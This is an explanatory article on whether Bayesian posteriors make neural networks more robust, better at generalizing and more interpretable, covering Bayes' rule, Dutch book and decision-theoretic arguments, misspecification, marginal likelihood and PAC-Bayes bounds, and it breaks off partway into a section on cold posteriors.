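# Robustness, generalization and interpretability as reasons for Bayesian uncertainty quantification in machine learning

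## What is a posterior over parameters, and what is it supposed to do for a model?

Bayesian machine learning fits a statistical model by finding a probability distribution over its parameters, called the posterior. Ordinary training chooses one value for each parameter, whereas a Bayesian method considers many possible values, weights them by their agreement with the data and with prior assumptions, and averages their predictions. The mathematics goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century, and researchers have applied it to neural networks since the early 1990s. Advocates expect it to yield usable estimates of uncertainty and models that generalize better, hold up better under changed conditions and are easier to interpret. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and 23 colleagues make this case in *Position* (2024). Much of the criticism concerns the amount of computation required.

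### Parameters and point estimates

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line fitted to points on a graph has two, the slope and the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. A neural network may have anywhere from a few hundred to many billions. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. Most of the parameters are the weights in those sums.

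Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers in the training data, and gradient descent lowers that score step by step. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write one step as

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where w is the full list of weights, L is the loss, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small step size. After many such steps the procedure stops at a single setting of the weights, a point estimate. With the usual choices of loss, low loss means that the model gives high probability to the training data. The setting with the lowest loss of all is then the maximum-likelihood estimate.

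A finite data set rarely determines a single parameter setting. Arbel and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, a finite set of observations is compatible with infinitely many general rules, and that a network with more parameters than training examples can fit any answers to those examples. Two settings can therefore fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for the next input. A point estimate keeps only one setting, so it doesn't show that others would predict differently.

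### From prior to prediction

Write θ for the parameters and D for the data. Bayes' rule is

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is the probability distribution over the parameters before seeing the data. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability the model assigns to the observed data when its parameters are θ. Multiplying the two and dividing by p(D) gives the posterior, p(θ | D), the distribution over the parameters given the data. The divisor p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to one. It is called the "evidence" or "marginal likelihood" and is also used to compare models.

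Nobody wants a distribution over weights for its own sake. To predict an outcome y* for a new input x*, one averages over it:

p(y* | x*, D) = ∫ p(y* | x*, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Each setting of the parameters gives a prediction, and the integral averages these predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its setting. This is called Bayesian model averaging, and the result is the posterior predictive distribution. It resembles the individual predictions where the plausible settings agree and is more spread out where they disagree.

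In ordinary training, practitioners commonly add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Papamarkou and colleagues show that minimizing this sum amounts to finding the highest point of a posterior whose prior is a bell curve centred on zero. A Bayesian method also takes the rest of the posterior into account.

Suppose a machine has worked in three trials out of three, and the model's only parameter, θ, is the rate at which it works. The likelihood is θ × θ × θ = θ³, which is largest at θ = 1, so the maximum-likelihood estimate implies that the machine never fails. Murphy (2006), in *Binomial and multinomial distributions*, considers the opposite case, in which three coin tosses all land tails. The maximum-likelihood estimate then predicts that heads can never come up, which Murphy calls an example of overfitting.

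Now take a uniform prior, under which every rate between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the outset. The posterior is proportional to θ³, and rescaling gives 4θ³. Statisticians call this curve Beta(4,1), a member of the family of curves proportional to θ^(a−1) (1−θ)^(b−1), here with a = 4 and b = 1. The predicted chance that the machine works next time is

∫ θ × 4θ³ dθ = 4/5 = 0.8

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The general formula, Laplace's rule of succession, is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

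Even with a prior, the posterior in this example peaks at θ = 1, the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the correction comes entirely from averaging over the posterior. Averaging can also give a different answer from plugging in one sensible value of θ. Here it gives a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57, that the machine works in all of the next three trials, while a fixed rate of 0.8 would give 0.51. The averaged probability is higher because each further success would be evidence of a high rate.

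With 300 successes in 300 trials, the rule gives 301/302, or 0.997, which for most purposes is the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate, still 1.0. After three successes in three trials, 95% of the posterior lies above a rate of 0.47; after 300 in 300, 95% lies above 0.99. More data also reduces the prior's influence. Murphy compares a weak prior, equivalent to two imaginary tosses, with a strong one equivalent to twenty, both centred on one half. After three heads in ten real tosses, the predicted probability of heads is 0.33 with the weak prior and 0.43 with the strong one. After 300 heads in 1,000, it is about 0.30 with either. So the Bayesian answer differs most from the maximum-likelihood one when data are scarce, which is also when it depends most on the choice of prior. Data can be scarce in this sense even for a large network trained on many examples, because it has so many weights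 to estimate.

### The words in the dispute

The machine example contains two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise and would remain even if the right model were known. An engineer who knew that the rate was exactly 0.8 still couldn't be sure how the next trial would go. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model or parameters are right, and here it is the spread of Beta(4,1). Epistemic uncertainty makes up one sixth of the variance of the next outcome after three trials, and about 0.33% after three hundred.

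In a network, epistemic uncertainty should also depend on the input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows a model trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions are wrong and the uncertainty band around them widens. People hope a posterior will behave this way, though a one-dimensional curve is an easy test.

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the predictions to which it assigns 80% probability should come true. Calibration differs from accuracy, because someone who gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but can't call tosses better than chance.

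Generalization means accuracy on new data drawn from the same source as the training data. Robustness means keeping accuracy and calibration when the inputs differ from the training data. The difference may be accidental, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, or deliberate, as when an attacker alters an image to fool a classifier. A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data the model receives in use.

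Interpretability is the least precise of these terms. It covers how well people can understand a model's parameters, its predictions or its stated uncertainty, and a method might make the uncertainty easier to understand without doing the same for the parameters.

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters describes the process that generated the data. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the settings the model allows. If all of them are wrong, more data will typically concentrate the posterior around the least bad one, and its narrowness can be mistaken for knowledge of the true process.

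### How anyone computes it

A simple integral was enough for the machine, but a network's integrals have as many dimensions as the network has weights, and no formula solves them. In practice, "full Bayesian inference" therefore means sampling that is accurate enough to stand in for the exact posterior. Any method that uses less computation is called approximate inference.

Five methods recur in the literature. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve, around a trained network's weights, using the curvature of the loss at that point. Variational inference searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the space of weights, designed to visit settings in proportion to their posterior probability. Averaging the predictions of the visited settings approximates the integral.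 Monte Carlo dropout switches off randomly chosen units at prediction time and uses the spread of repeated predictions as a measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts.

Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are a Bayesian method. Papamarkou and colleagues treat "Bayesian" as a matter of degree, and say ensembles are often closer to the true posterior predictive distribution than many approximations designed for that purpose. In *Position*, a later paper arguing for sampling, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) accept ensembles as a strong baseline but argue that they validly approximate the posterior only in special cases. This matters to the wider debate because every success of an ensemble is evidence for Bayesian averaging under the broad definition, but for a simpler rival under the strict one.

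### Where the idea came from

Claims about the benefits of Bayesian neural networks date from about the time the networks were introduced. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, used Bayesian methods to put error bars on a network's parameters and outputs and to compare networks by their evidence, p(D) in Bayes' rule. A very flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it assigns less to the one observed. The evidence therefore penalizes needless complexity without a separate rule. MacKay reported that evidence correlated well with generalization when the model was well matched to the problem. A year later, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp added adjustable Gaussian noise to the weights to limit the information they held. Their method was a precursor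 of today's variational methods.

The fullest early treatment was Neal's 1995 University of Toronto thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*. Neal addressed two difficulties. The prior over a network's weights has no obvious relation to what a person knows beforehand, and integrating over the posterior takes a great deal of computation. For the first, he devised priors that behave sensibly as the network's size goes to infinity. For the second, he used hybrid Monte Carlo, an MCMC method based on simulating physical motion, which outperformed simple random walks. He got good results with large networks on small data sets, and concluded that a Bayesian does not need to use a smaller network when there is less data. His method could also be used to identify relevant inputs, which made the models modestly more interpretable.

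Both difficulties Neal described remain. The thesis *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) says that the effects of individual weights are not interpretable, which rules out informative priors on them. It also notes that Bayesian inference, unlike maximum likelihood, does not scale to large networks and datasets.

### The 2024 position

Papamarkou and colleagues begin by arguing that deep learning research focuses too much on predictive accuracy on large image and language data sets, and too little on uncertainty, small or scientific data sets, and tasks that change over time. They argue that Bayesian deep learning could provide uncertainty estimates and improve interpretability, generalization and robustness.

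That list rests partly on specific arguments. A system with a trustworthy measure of uncertainty can pass doubtful cases to a human expert or put off a decision until more data arrive. When examples are few, a prior can supply expert knowledge, and averaging over parameters guards against overfitting. Putting priors on the settings that engineers usually tune by hand reduces that work. Averaging over several model structures reduces the harm when any one of them is misspecified. Another argument contrasts Bayesian models with conformal prediction, a non-Bayesian technique that puts guaranteed error bands around a model's outputs. Conformal prediction requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, whereas Bayesian models can handle data with dependence across time and space.

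Their opening illustration is less persuasive. In January 2024 they asked two chat assistants whether the chemical formula for sulfuric acid denoted osmium tetroxide. Bing Chat's reply was yes with 100% confidence, and Llama-2-70B's was yes with 90%. Both replies are overconfident, but calibration is a property of many answers, and a percentage written into a chatbot's reply is not a posterior predictive probability. The example shows a need for better uncertainty estimates, but not that a posterior would provide them.

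The support for the separate claims is also uneven. On interpretability, the paper's introduction promises a probabilistic understanding of a network's parameters, but a later passage concedes that interpreting parameters may matter less when a network has far more of them than the data require. It adds that reproducible, interpretable inferences from deep networks still need research. On generalization, the paper acknowledges that non-Bayesian methods typically do better on standard image benchmarks, which measure only predictive performance. Advocates can fairly reply that these benchmarks have plenty of data and so resemble the 300 trials more than the three, but that reply narrows the claim to problems with less data.

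The paper attributes the "sluggish" adoption of Bayesian methods to technical difficulties, not to large models having made uncertainty obsolete. Exact inference takes too much computation, approximations often capture only one region of a posterior that has many, and meaningful priors over weights are hard to write down. The paper identifies scalability as the main obstacle. A follow-up commentary by one of its authors, Neptune's *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI* (2025), adds that the methods remain harder to use than standard deep learning, even though some approximations now need only marginally more computation than ordinary training.

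The most consequential passage of the 2024 paper is a concession. Uncertainty estimates, the authors write, should not come at the price of worse predictions, and their computing cost has to match that of point estimation. Otherwise it might be more prudent to spend the computing on making the model more accurate. Few critics ask for more than that. It turns a dispute about principles into one about prices, and leaves four questions of fact, any of which could come out differently from the others:

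1. Does averaging over a posterior reduce error on new data from the same source, compared with a point estimate of the same model?
2. When inputs drift from the training data, or someone alters them on purpose, do accuracy and calibration suffer less?
3. Do people come to understand the parameters, the predictions or the stated uncertainty any better?
4. How much extra computing do training and prediction take, and what would the same computing have bought if spent on a larger model or a cheaper method?

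## Why would averaging over a posterior be the right way to predict?

Many Bayesians would favour averaging over a posterior even without experiments comparing it with a point estimate. They argue from consistency that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, that a rational person revises them by Bayes' rule, and that a prediction based on them must therefore average over the posterior. The statistician Abraham Wald reached a similar conclusion from premises that are not about belief. Each step is sound under its own assumptions, but neural networks rarely meet those assumptions.

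### Bets and beliefs

The best-known defence of the probability rules treats a degree of belief as the price a person would pay for a bet. Someone who is 75% confident in a claim will pay up to $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is also 30% confident that the claim is false, and so will pay $30 for the opposite bet. Exactly one of the bets wins, so this person spends $105 to get back $100.

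Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Anyone whose prices break the rules of probability is vulnerable to one. If the allowed bets are suitably limited, nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the rules.

In practice, a person can easily avoid the sure loss by refusing to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* adds that if the bookmaker reversed every bet, the same person would have a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek has called a "Czech Book". The argument is more useful as a test for inconsistency than as advice about how to avoid losing money.

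Other arguments do not rely on a bookmaker. The physicist Richard Cox started from requirements on consistent reasoning about plausibility, and the statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences among actions. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out five axioms in Savage's tradition. For example, preferences must be transitive, and new information must not change which of two certain outcomes is better. The axioms also require that a person can match any event with a standard event of known probability, much as one measures a length against a ruler. It follows that degrees of belief behave as probabilities, that the person should revise them using conditional probability, and that the person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. No one has beliefs that precise, so the result describes an ideal.

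Nothing so far favours a posterior over a point estimate, because an ordinary classifier's output probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, so nobody can make a Dutch book against its forecast for a single image. The two approaches differ in how they learn.

Consider again the machine that worked in three trials out of three. Before the trials an engineer has a uniform prior over its success rate. That implies a probability of 1/4 that all three trials succeed and, if they do, of 4/5 that a fourth will. But the engineer plans to switch to the maximum-likelihood estimate after three successes, and so to become certain of the fourth. A bookmaker who knows the plan can make three trades:

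- Before the trials he pays the engineer $80 for a bet that wins $100 if the fourth trial succeeds. The bet is off, and he gets his money back, unless the first three succeed.
- He also sells the engineer, for $5, a bet that wins $20 if the first three succeed.
- If they do succeed, he sells the engineer a $100 bet on the fourth trial for $100, which by then looks like a fair price.

If the first three trials succeed, the payoffs of the two bets on the fourth cancel out, leaving the engineer $20 down. The side bet returns that $20 but cost $5, so the engineer loses $5 overall. If any of the first three trials fails, the engineer still loses the $5 paid for the side bet. Averaging over the posterior would have avoided this guaranteed loss by keeping the price of the last bet at $80.

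This is a real objection to mixing the two approaches, but it applies only to someone who had a prior. A person who trains a network without any earlier opinion about its weights never quoted the $80 price. The argument also supports only planning to update by Bayes' rule, and doesn't settle whether one must follow the plan when the evidence arrives. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (Gallow, 2019) points out that the theorems behind the argument need substantial assumptions about what evidence might turn up.

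### The best forecast by one's own lights

Suppose the prior and likelihood do express someone's beliefs. The posterior predictive distribution is then that person's probability for the next outcome, because the rules of probability require them to average over whatever they don't know. Reporting it is also the best policy under the log score, the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. If p is the distribution the forecaster believes and q the one they report, the expected score is

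Σ p(y) log q(y)

This falls short of its maximum by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), which is zero only when q equals p.

For the machine, p gives success a probability of 0.8. The expected score is −0.50 for reporting 0.8 and −0.93 for reporting 0.99. For reporting 1, the maximum-likelihood answer, it is minus infinity, because a single failure would score minus infinity.

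Other ways of scoring predictions also lead to averaging over the posterior. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, proves that the rule with the lowest expected loss overall picks, for each data set, the action with the lowest expected loss under the posterior. With squared error, that action is to report the posterior mean.

All these expectations depend on the forecaster's own beliefs, so they don't guarantee that 0.8 will score better than 1. If the machine never fails, the forecast of 1 scores a perfect 0 every time, while 0.8 scores −0.22.

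### Wald's complete class theorem

Wald's theorem appeals to statisticians who distrust priors because it compares methods separately under each possible parameter value. One method dominates another if its expected loss is never higher and is lower for at least one value. A method is admissible if no other method dominates it. Wald showed that when the parameter has finitely many possible values, the admissible methods are exactly those that are Bayesian for some prior that gives every value positive probability.

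Rougier uses a picture to prove that every admissible method is Bayesian for some prior. If the parameter has two possible values, each method has two expected losses, which can be plotted as a point. Choosing between two methods at random gives every point on the line between them, so the attainable points fill a convex shape. The admissible ones lie along its lower-left edge. A prior assigns weights to the two losses, and methods with equal weighted loss lie on a straight line whose slope depends on those weights. The lowest such line that touches the shape meets it at the Bayesian method for that prior. As the slope varies, the point of contact traces out the whole edge.

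When there are infinitely many parameter values, the result needs more technical conditions and a looser definition of a prior. Lecture notes from Simon Fraser University state that every admissible procedure is Bayesian, though perhaps only for an improper prior, one whose total weight is infinite. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* uses limits of a sequence of priors instead.

That extension includes some methods that few would call Bayesian. Suppose we estimate the machine's success rate from three trials, with squared error as the loss. At a true rate of one half, the maximum-likelihood estimate has an expected loss of 0.083 and Laplace's rule has one of 0.03. At a true rate of 1, the losses are 0 and 0.04, so neither method dominates the other. Bayesian estimates with a Beta(ε, ε) prior approach the maximum-likelihood estimate as ε goes to 0 and the prior concentrates near 0 and 1.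 The theorem therefore gives no reason to abandon maximum likelihood here.

Charles Stein showed that another estimator dominates maximum likelihood under squared error when the means of three or more normal distributions are estimated together. A network has far more than three parameters, so the finding suggests that maximum likelihood may be improvable there too, though Stein's setting is much simpler.

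Rougier also warns that an admissible method is not necessarily better than an inadmissible one. Some Bayesian method does at least as well as the inadmissible one everywhere and better somewhere, but nobody may know which prior it uses. The comparison also assumes that the methods need about the same amount of computing, which is seldom true of a network's posterior and its point estimate. A separate literature covers what is rational when the computing a method needs counts against it.

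### Priors that nobody believes

The forecasting argument needs a prior that expresses somebody's beliefs, but the usual bell curve centred on zero doesn't express anyone's belief about a particular weight in a neural network. Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, note that statisticians often choose priors for convenience, particularly in large models, and often choose likelihoods the same way. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, says of statistics in general that a prior contains infinitely many probability statements, and nobody has time to work out what they believe about each.

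Consistency alone can't make up for this, because a person with a consistent prior can still fail to learn from data. Suppose someone believes that all sequences of successes and failures are equally probable. After 300 successes, Bayes' rule still gives them a probability of one half for success on the next trial. They obey every axiom, and no one can make a Dutch book against them. Philosophers call the task of ruling out such priors the problem of the priors. Subjective Bayesians accept any consistent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements such as spreading belief evenly unless there is a reason not to.

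In practice, users of Bayesian neural networks can judge a prior by the functions it produces. Each setting of the weights defines a function from inputs to outputs, so a prior over weights implies a prior over functions. Users can draw weights from the prior, plot the resulting functions and check whether they look plausible. Neal's work on very large networks in the 1990s took this view. Gaussian processes do away with weights, so the user specifies directly how smooth the function should be and how much it should vary.

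This is a good answer for a curve relating dose to response, where a scientist may have firm views about smoothness. It is much weaker for a function from a million pixels to a thousand labels. There the prior mostly discourages extreme fits, and its merit depends on how well the resulting model predicts. Good predictions may be enough to justify using the prior, but that justification no longer relies on the claim that a rational person must average over a posterior.

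The theorems concern exact posteriors, so approximation weakens the claim further. A Gaussian around one trained solution is not what Bayes' rule yields from the stated prior, so the betting argument for updating doesn't cover it. The Gaussian may still predict well, perhaps better than the exact posterior if the prior is poor. Philosophers have begun to measure degrees of inconsistency and to ask why less of it is better, but none of the theorems above implies that a closer approximation predicts more accurately.

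### Certainty about the wrong answer

The likelihood causes more trouble than the prior because, as Jewson notes, more data can reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally do not correct a misspecified likelihood.

A straight line fitted to curved data shows how this happens. Let the true rule be y = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the model be a line plus Gaussian noise. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3, and the misfit is treated as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The posterior for the line's height has a standard deviation of about 0.03 with 100 points and about 0.003 with 10,000. At x = 0 the true value is 0, so with 10,000 points the line is wrong there by more than a hundred posterior standard deviations. Slides from the University of Edinburgh's *Model mismatch* lecture describe the posterior from a similar fit as "very certain despite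 blatant misfit".

The predictive distribution does less badly within the range of the data. The model treats the curve as noise, so its band extends about 0.6 on either side of the line and includes most of the true values. Outside that range, the band is too narrow. At x = 3, the model still predicts about 1/3, give or take 0.6, but the true value is 9.

Jewson explains that, under standard technical conditions, such a posterior settles on the "least bad" value, the one whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the process that made the data. However, the posterior's width no longer matches how much the estimate would vary from one sample to another, so a 95% interval may not cover even that value 95% of the time. The value can also be a poor one for practical purposes, because the log score penalizes near-zero probabilities so heavily that a single outlier can move it a long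 way.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a case in which the posterior fails to settle on the best value at any reasonable sample size. In the simplest version, a coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1 and y is noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The model averages over polynomials of every degree up to 50, including the flat line, and its only false assumption is that the noise is equally large everywhere.

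With 100 data points, the averaged curve bends to follow the noise, even though the points at zero lie exactly on the correct line and should help. In related experiments with many candidate inputs, of which only four mattered, the posterior moved towards needlessly complex models and underestimated its own squared error. Standard Bayesian averaging eventually recovered, but it needed more data when the model allowed 100 inputs than when it allowed 50. With the noise assumption corrected, it did very well.

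The failure occurs because getting a good log score can conflict with finding the right line. A mixture of complicated curves that agree at zero and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with x, which no single curve in the model can do. The mixture therefore gets a better log score than the best single curve, even as its average drifts away from the right line. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for someone who cares only about the log score. They call their example "evilly chosen", and they demonstrated the failure by simulation but did not prove it. The failure is not an argument for point estimates, because maximum likelihood overfitted the same data more severely, and standard forms of cross-validation also had serious problems.

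Misspecification can also undermine averaging over different models. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, re-examined a well-known comparison of nine versions of a model of the economy, in which one version had a posterior probability of 0.99. They repeated the comparison on 1,000 resamples of the data. In 35% of them, one version again had a probability above 0.99, but which version it was varied among five. A study of speech processing in the brain had a similar problem. The original data gave a probability of 1.00 that sound entered the network through one region, but a noticeable share of resamples pointed conclusively to another.

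Oelrich and colleagues traced the instability in linear regression, using the Bayes factor, the ratio of two models' evidence. When both models assume noise variance σ² and the true variance is σ*², the variance of its logarithm from sample to sample is

(σ*²/σ²) × d²/σ² + ½ (σ*²/σ²)² × f

Here d is the distance between the two models' best approximations to the truth, and f measures the flexibility the models do not share. Overconfidence is therefore likely when models differ widely, are flexible in different ways, or assume too little noise. Papamarkou and colleagues argue that averaging over several structures reduces the harm when any one is misspecified. Overconfidence weakens this argument, because averaging has little effect if nearly all the weight goes to a single structure.

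### Bayesian remedies

The oldest remedy is to check the model and change it. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (Yan, Mills and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian practice as a cycle of setting up a model, computing the posterior, examining the fit, and starting again if the fit is poor. A plot of the errors would immediately show that the straight line fits poorly. Statisticians can also vary the assumptions slightly and see whether the conclusions change. This is good advice, but the consistency argument doesn't cover it, because Bayes' rule doesn't specify when to add a model to those already being considered. It is also much harder to see what to change in a large network.

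Stacking weights several models by how well their combination predicts held-out data. Suppose one model fixes the machine's success rate at 0.2, another fixes it at 0.7, and the true rate is 0.5. If the two models start out equally probable, then after 50 successes in 100 trials the posterior odds are about 800,000 to one for 0.7, so Bayesian model averaging predicts 0.7. Stacking would give the models weights of about 40% and 60% and predict 0.5. In *We're still trying to get to meta-Bayes*, a blog post about the paper by Oelrich and colleagues, Gelman (2024) writes that stacking and similar methods seem to work much better than Bayesian averaging over separate models. For continuous parameters, he is usually happy with full Bayes. He admits that this division is unsatisfying, since one can embed separate models in a continuous family or split a continuous family into separate models.

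A third approach changes Bayes' rule itself. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w:

p_w(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ)^w p(θ)

With w = 0.5, 300 successes count as only 150, so the posterior is wider. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets the power by testing how well earlier data predict later data. In the polynomial example, the chosen power was about 0.4, which removed most of the damage. The method did little harm when the model was correct. But a single power can't correct the uncertainty of every parameter at once. In neural networks, powers above 1, known as cold posteriors, have worked better in some experiments, and researchers disagree about whether this indicates misspecification.

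One can also replace the log-likelihood with a different loss, such as one that limits the influence of outliers. Jewson describes the justification for such generalized posteriors, which starts from the fact that the ordinary posterior minimizes the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. The posterior is then a compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior, which makes sense even if the model is wrong, and changing the loss changes the compromise. But multiplying the loss by ten makes the posterior much narrower without changing the parameter value that minimizes the loss, so how far we can trust the posterior's width depends on how well we calibrate the scale of the loss.

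### Consistency and accuracy

Philosophers have tried to connect consistency with accuracy directly. According to the accuracy-dominance argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to James Joyce, any set of beliefs that breaks the probability rules is less accurate than some consistent set, whatever the facts are. The person who was 75% confident in a claim and 30% confident in its negation could switch to 72.5% and 27.5%. Their total squared error would fall from 0.1525 to 0.1513 if the claim is true, and from 1.0525 to 1.0513 if it is false.

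Making a forecast consistent is certain to reduce its error, but the reduction is tiny compared with the error from being wrong. Someone who gives the claim 10% and its negation 90% is consistent, yet has a total squared error of 1.62 if the claim is true. An inconsistent forecaster who knows something about the subject will easily beat a consistent one who doesn't.

The only real guarantee of accuracy is that if the parameters were drawn from the prior and the data were then drawn from the likelihood, no method would have a better average log score than the posterior predictive distribution. That average is taken over all the parameter values the prior allows, weighted by their prior probability. But a network's data come from a single process, which the prior may describe badly and the likelihood may not include. The only way to find out how much accuracy averaging gains or loses in that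 case is to test its predictions on new data.

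## Do models generalize better when predictions are averaged over a posterior?

On new data from the same source as the training data, predictions averaged over posterior samples are usually better than those of a single network trained on the same data. The size of the gain depends heavily on how well the single network was trained. In the first large test, in 2020, the averaged predictions were worse. Researchers had several theoretical reasons to expect a gain, though none guarantees one for a neural network.

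### Many settings that fit

Wilson and Izmailov made the best-known case for averaging in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). They argue that it matters most when many settings of the parameters fit the data about equally well but predict differently. After 300 successes in 300 trials, the plausible rates for the machine are so close together that averaging over them changes almost nothing. A large network, by contrast, usually has many well-fitting settings that predict differently. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues restate this point in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), writing that a network's posterior can contain many complementary solutions to the same problem.

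Suppose two settings fit the training data equally well, but give the correct label of a new image probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their average, 0.6, has a log score of −0.51, while picking one of the two settings at random would give −0.65 on average. If both settings had given 0.6, averaging would have gained nothing. Because the logarithm is concave, the average prediction never scores worse than its members do on average, and it gains more when they disagree more.

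But a trained network may predict better than a typical posterior sample, because training searches for a setting with unusually low loss. In the example, a network that landed on the first setting would score −0.11 and easily beat the average. To beat such a network, averaging has to gain more from disagreement between settings than it loses by including worse ones.

Statisticians have proved that averaging predictions over a posterior improves generalization for some simpler models. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) cites results in which the posterior predictive distribution dominates predictions from a point estimate, in some cases even when the model is misspecified. It also cites the good performance of deep ensembles.

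### The marginal likelihood

A second argument concerns the choice between models. It relies on the marginal likelihood, or evidence, the p(D) of Bayes' rule, which penalizes needless flexibility. Compare two models of ten coin tosses. One assumes that the coin is fair, and the other gives it an unknown bias with a uniform prior. For a given sequence with h heads, the evidence is

fair coin: (1/2)¹⁰ = 0.00098

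unknown bias: ∫ θ^h (1−θ)^(10−h) dθ = h! (10−h)! / 11!

With five heads, the flexible second model's evidence is 0.00036, and the fair coin's is 2.7 times as high, because the second model assigns much of its probability to lopsided sequences. With nine heads, the second model's evidence is 0.0091, about nine times the fair coin's. The fair coin has the higher evidence up to seven heads, and the second model has the higher evidence from eight. Maximum likelihood has no such threshold, because the best-fitting bias always fits at least as well as a bias of one half.

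The evidence is related to generalization because, by the rules of probability, its logarithm equals the sum of the log scores a model would get by predicting each toss from the tosses before it. A model with high evidence has therefore made good predictions of data it had not yet used.

But the sum includes the earliest predictions, which depend almost entirely on the prior. Lotfi and colleagues objected to this in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022). They argue that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, whereas someone choosing a model wants to know how well it will predict after training. They found cases in which neural networks with higher marginal likelihood generalized worse.

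The coin models can show the same failure. Suppose the true rate of heads is 0.6 and 100 tosses give 60 heads. The fair-coin model then has about 10% more evidence than the flexible one. Yet the flexible model now predicts heads with probability 61/102, or about 0.598, which is much closer to the true rate than the fair-coin model's 0.5. Lotfi and colleagues propose scoring only the later data, conditional on the earlier data. If six of the first ten tosses were heads, the flexible model gives the other 90 tosses about twice the probability that the fair-coin model does.

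This is compatible with MacKay's early finding that evidence tracked generalization when the model suited the problem. But even a perfect ranking of models would only help choose an architecture or a prior. It wouldn't determine whether to average over the chosen model's parameters or train it in the ordinary way.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

The third argument comes from learning theory, in which a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) bound limits the error on new data with a stated confidence. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to distributions over parameters. Choose a distribution P before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent training examples, every distribution Q satisfies

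error(Q) ≤ training error(Q) + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ]

The KL divergence grows as Q moves away from P or becomes narrower. With 60,000 examples, a divergence of 5,000 and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the logarithm is 9.2 and the added term is √(5,009/120,000), or about 0.20. A training error of 2% would then guarantee an error below about 22% on new data. If the divergence were 50, the added term would be about 0.02.

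The bound is lower for a distribution that fits the data and stays broad, as a posterior seems to, but it doesn't justify the Bayesian posterior because it applies to a randomized predictor. This predictor draws one setting from Q for each new input and uses only that setting, whereas a Bayesian averages the predictions. For a majority vote over Q, the general bound on the error is twice as large, because the vote can be wrong whenever half of the settings are.

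Q can also be any distribution, such as a Gaussian placed around a trained network's weights, whether or not it resembles the posterior. A single setting of the weights has infinite divergence from a continuous P, so the formula gives no guarantee for a point estimate. That is a limitation of the formula, since ordinary networks often generalize well without such a guarantee.

For the log score, the Bayesian posterior is the best choice of Q under one version of the bound. Wenzel and colleagues discuss an analysis by Andrés Masegosa that starts from this result. That bound is loose, and under a tighter one the best choices are other distributions, whose members are explicitly encouraged to make different predictions. When the model is misspecified, these distributions can predict better than the Bayesian posterior.

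### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. The other classified IMDB film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. They obtained point estimates with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, and sampled the posterior with a form of MCMC that also uses batches.

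They sampled from a family of distributions with an adjustable temperature T:

p_T(θ | D) ∝ [ p(D | θ) p(θ) ]^(1/T)

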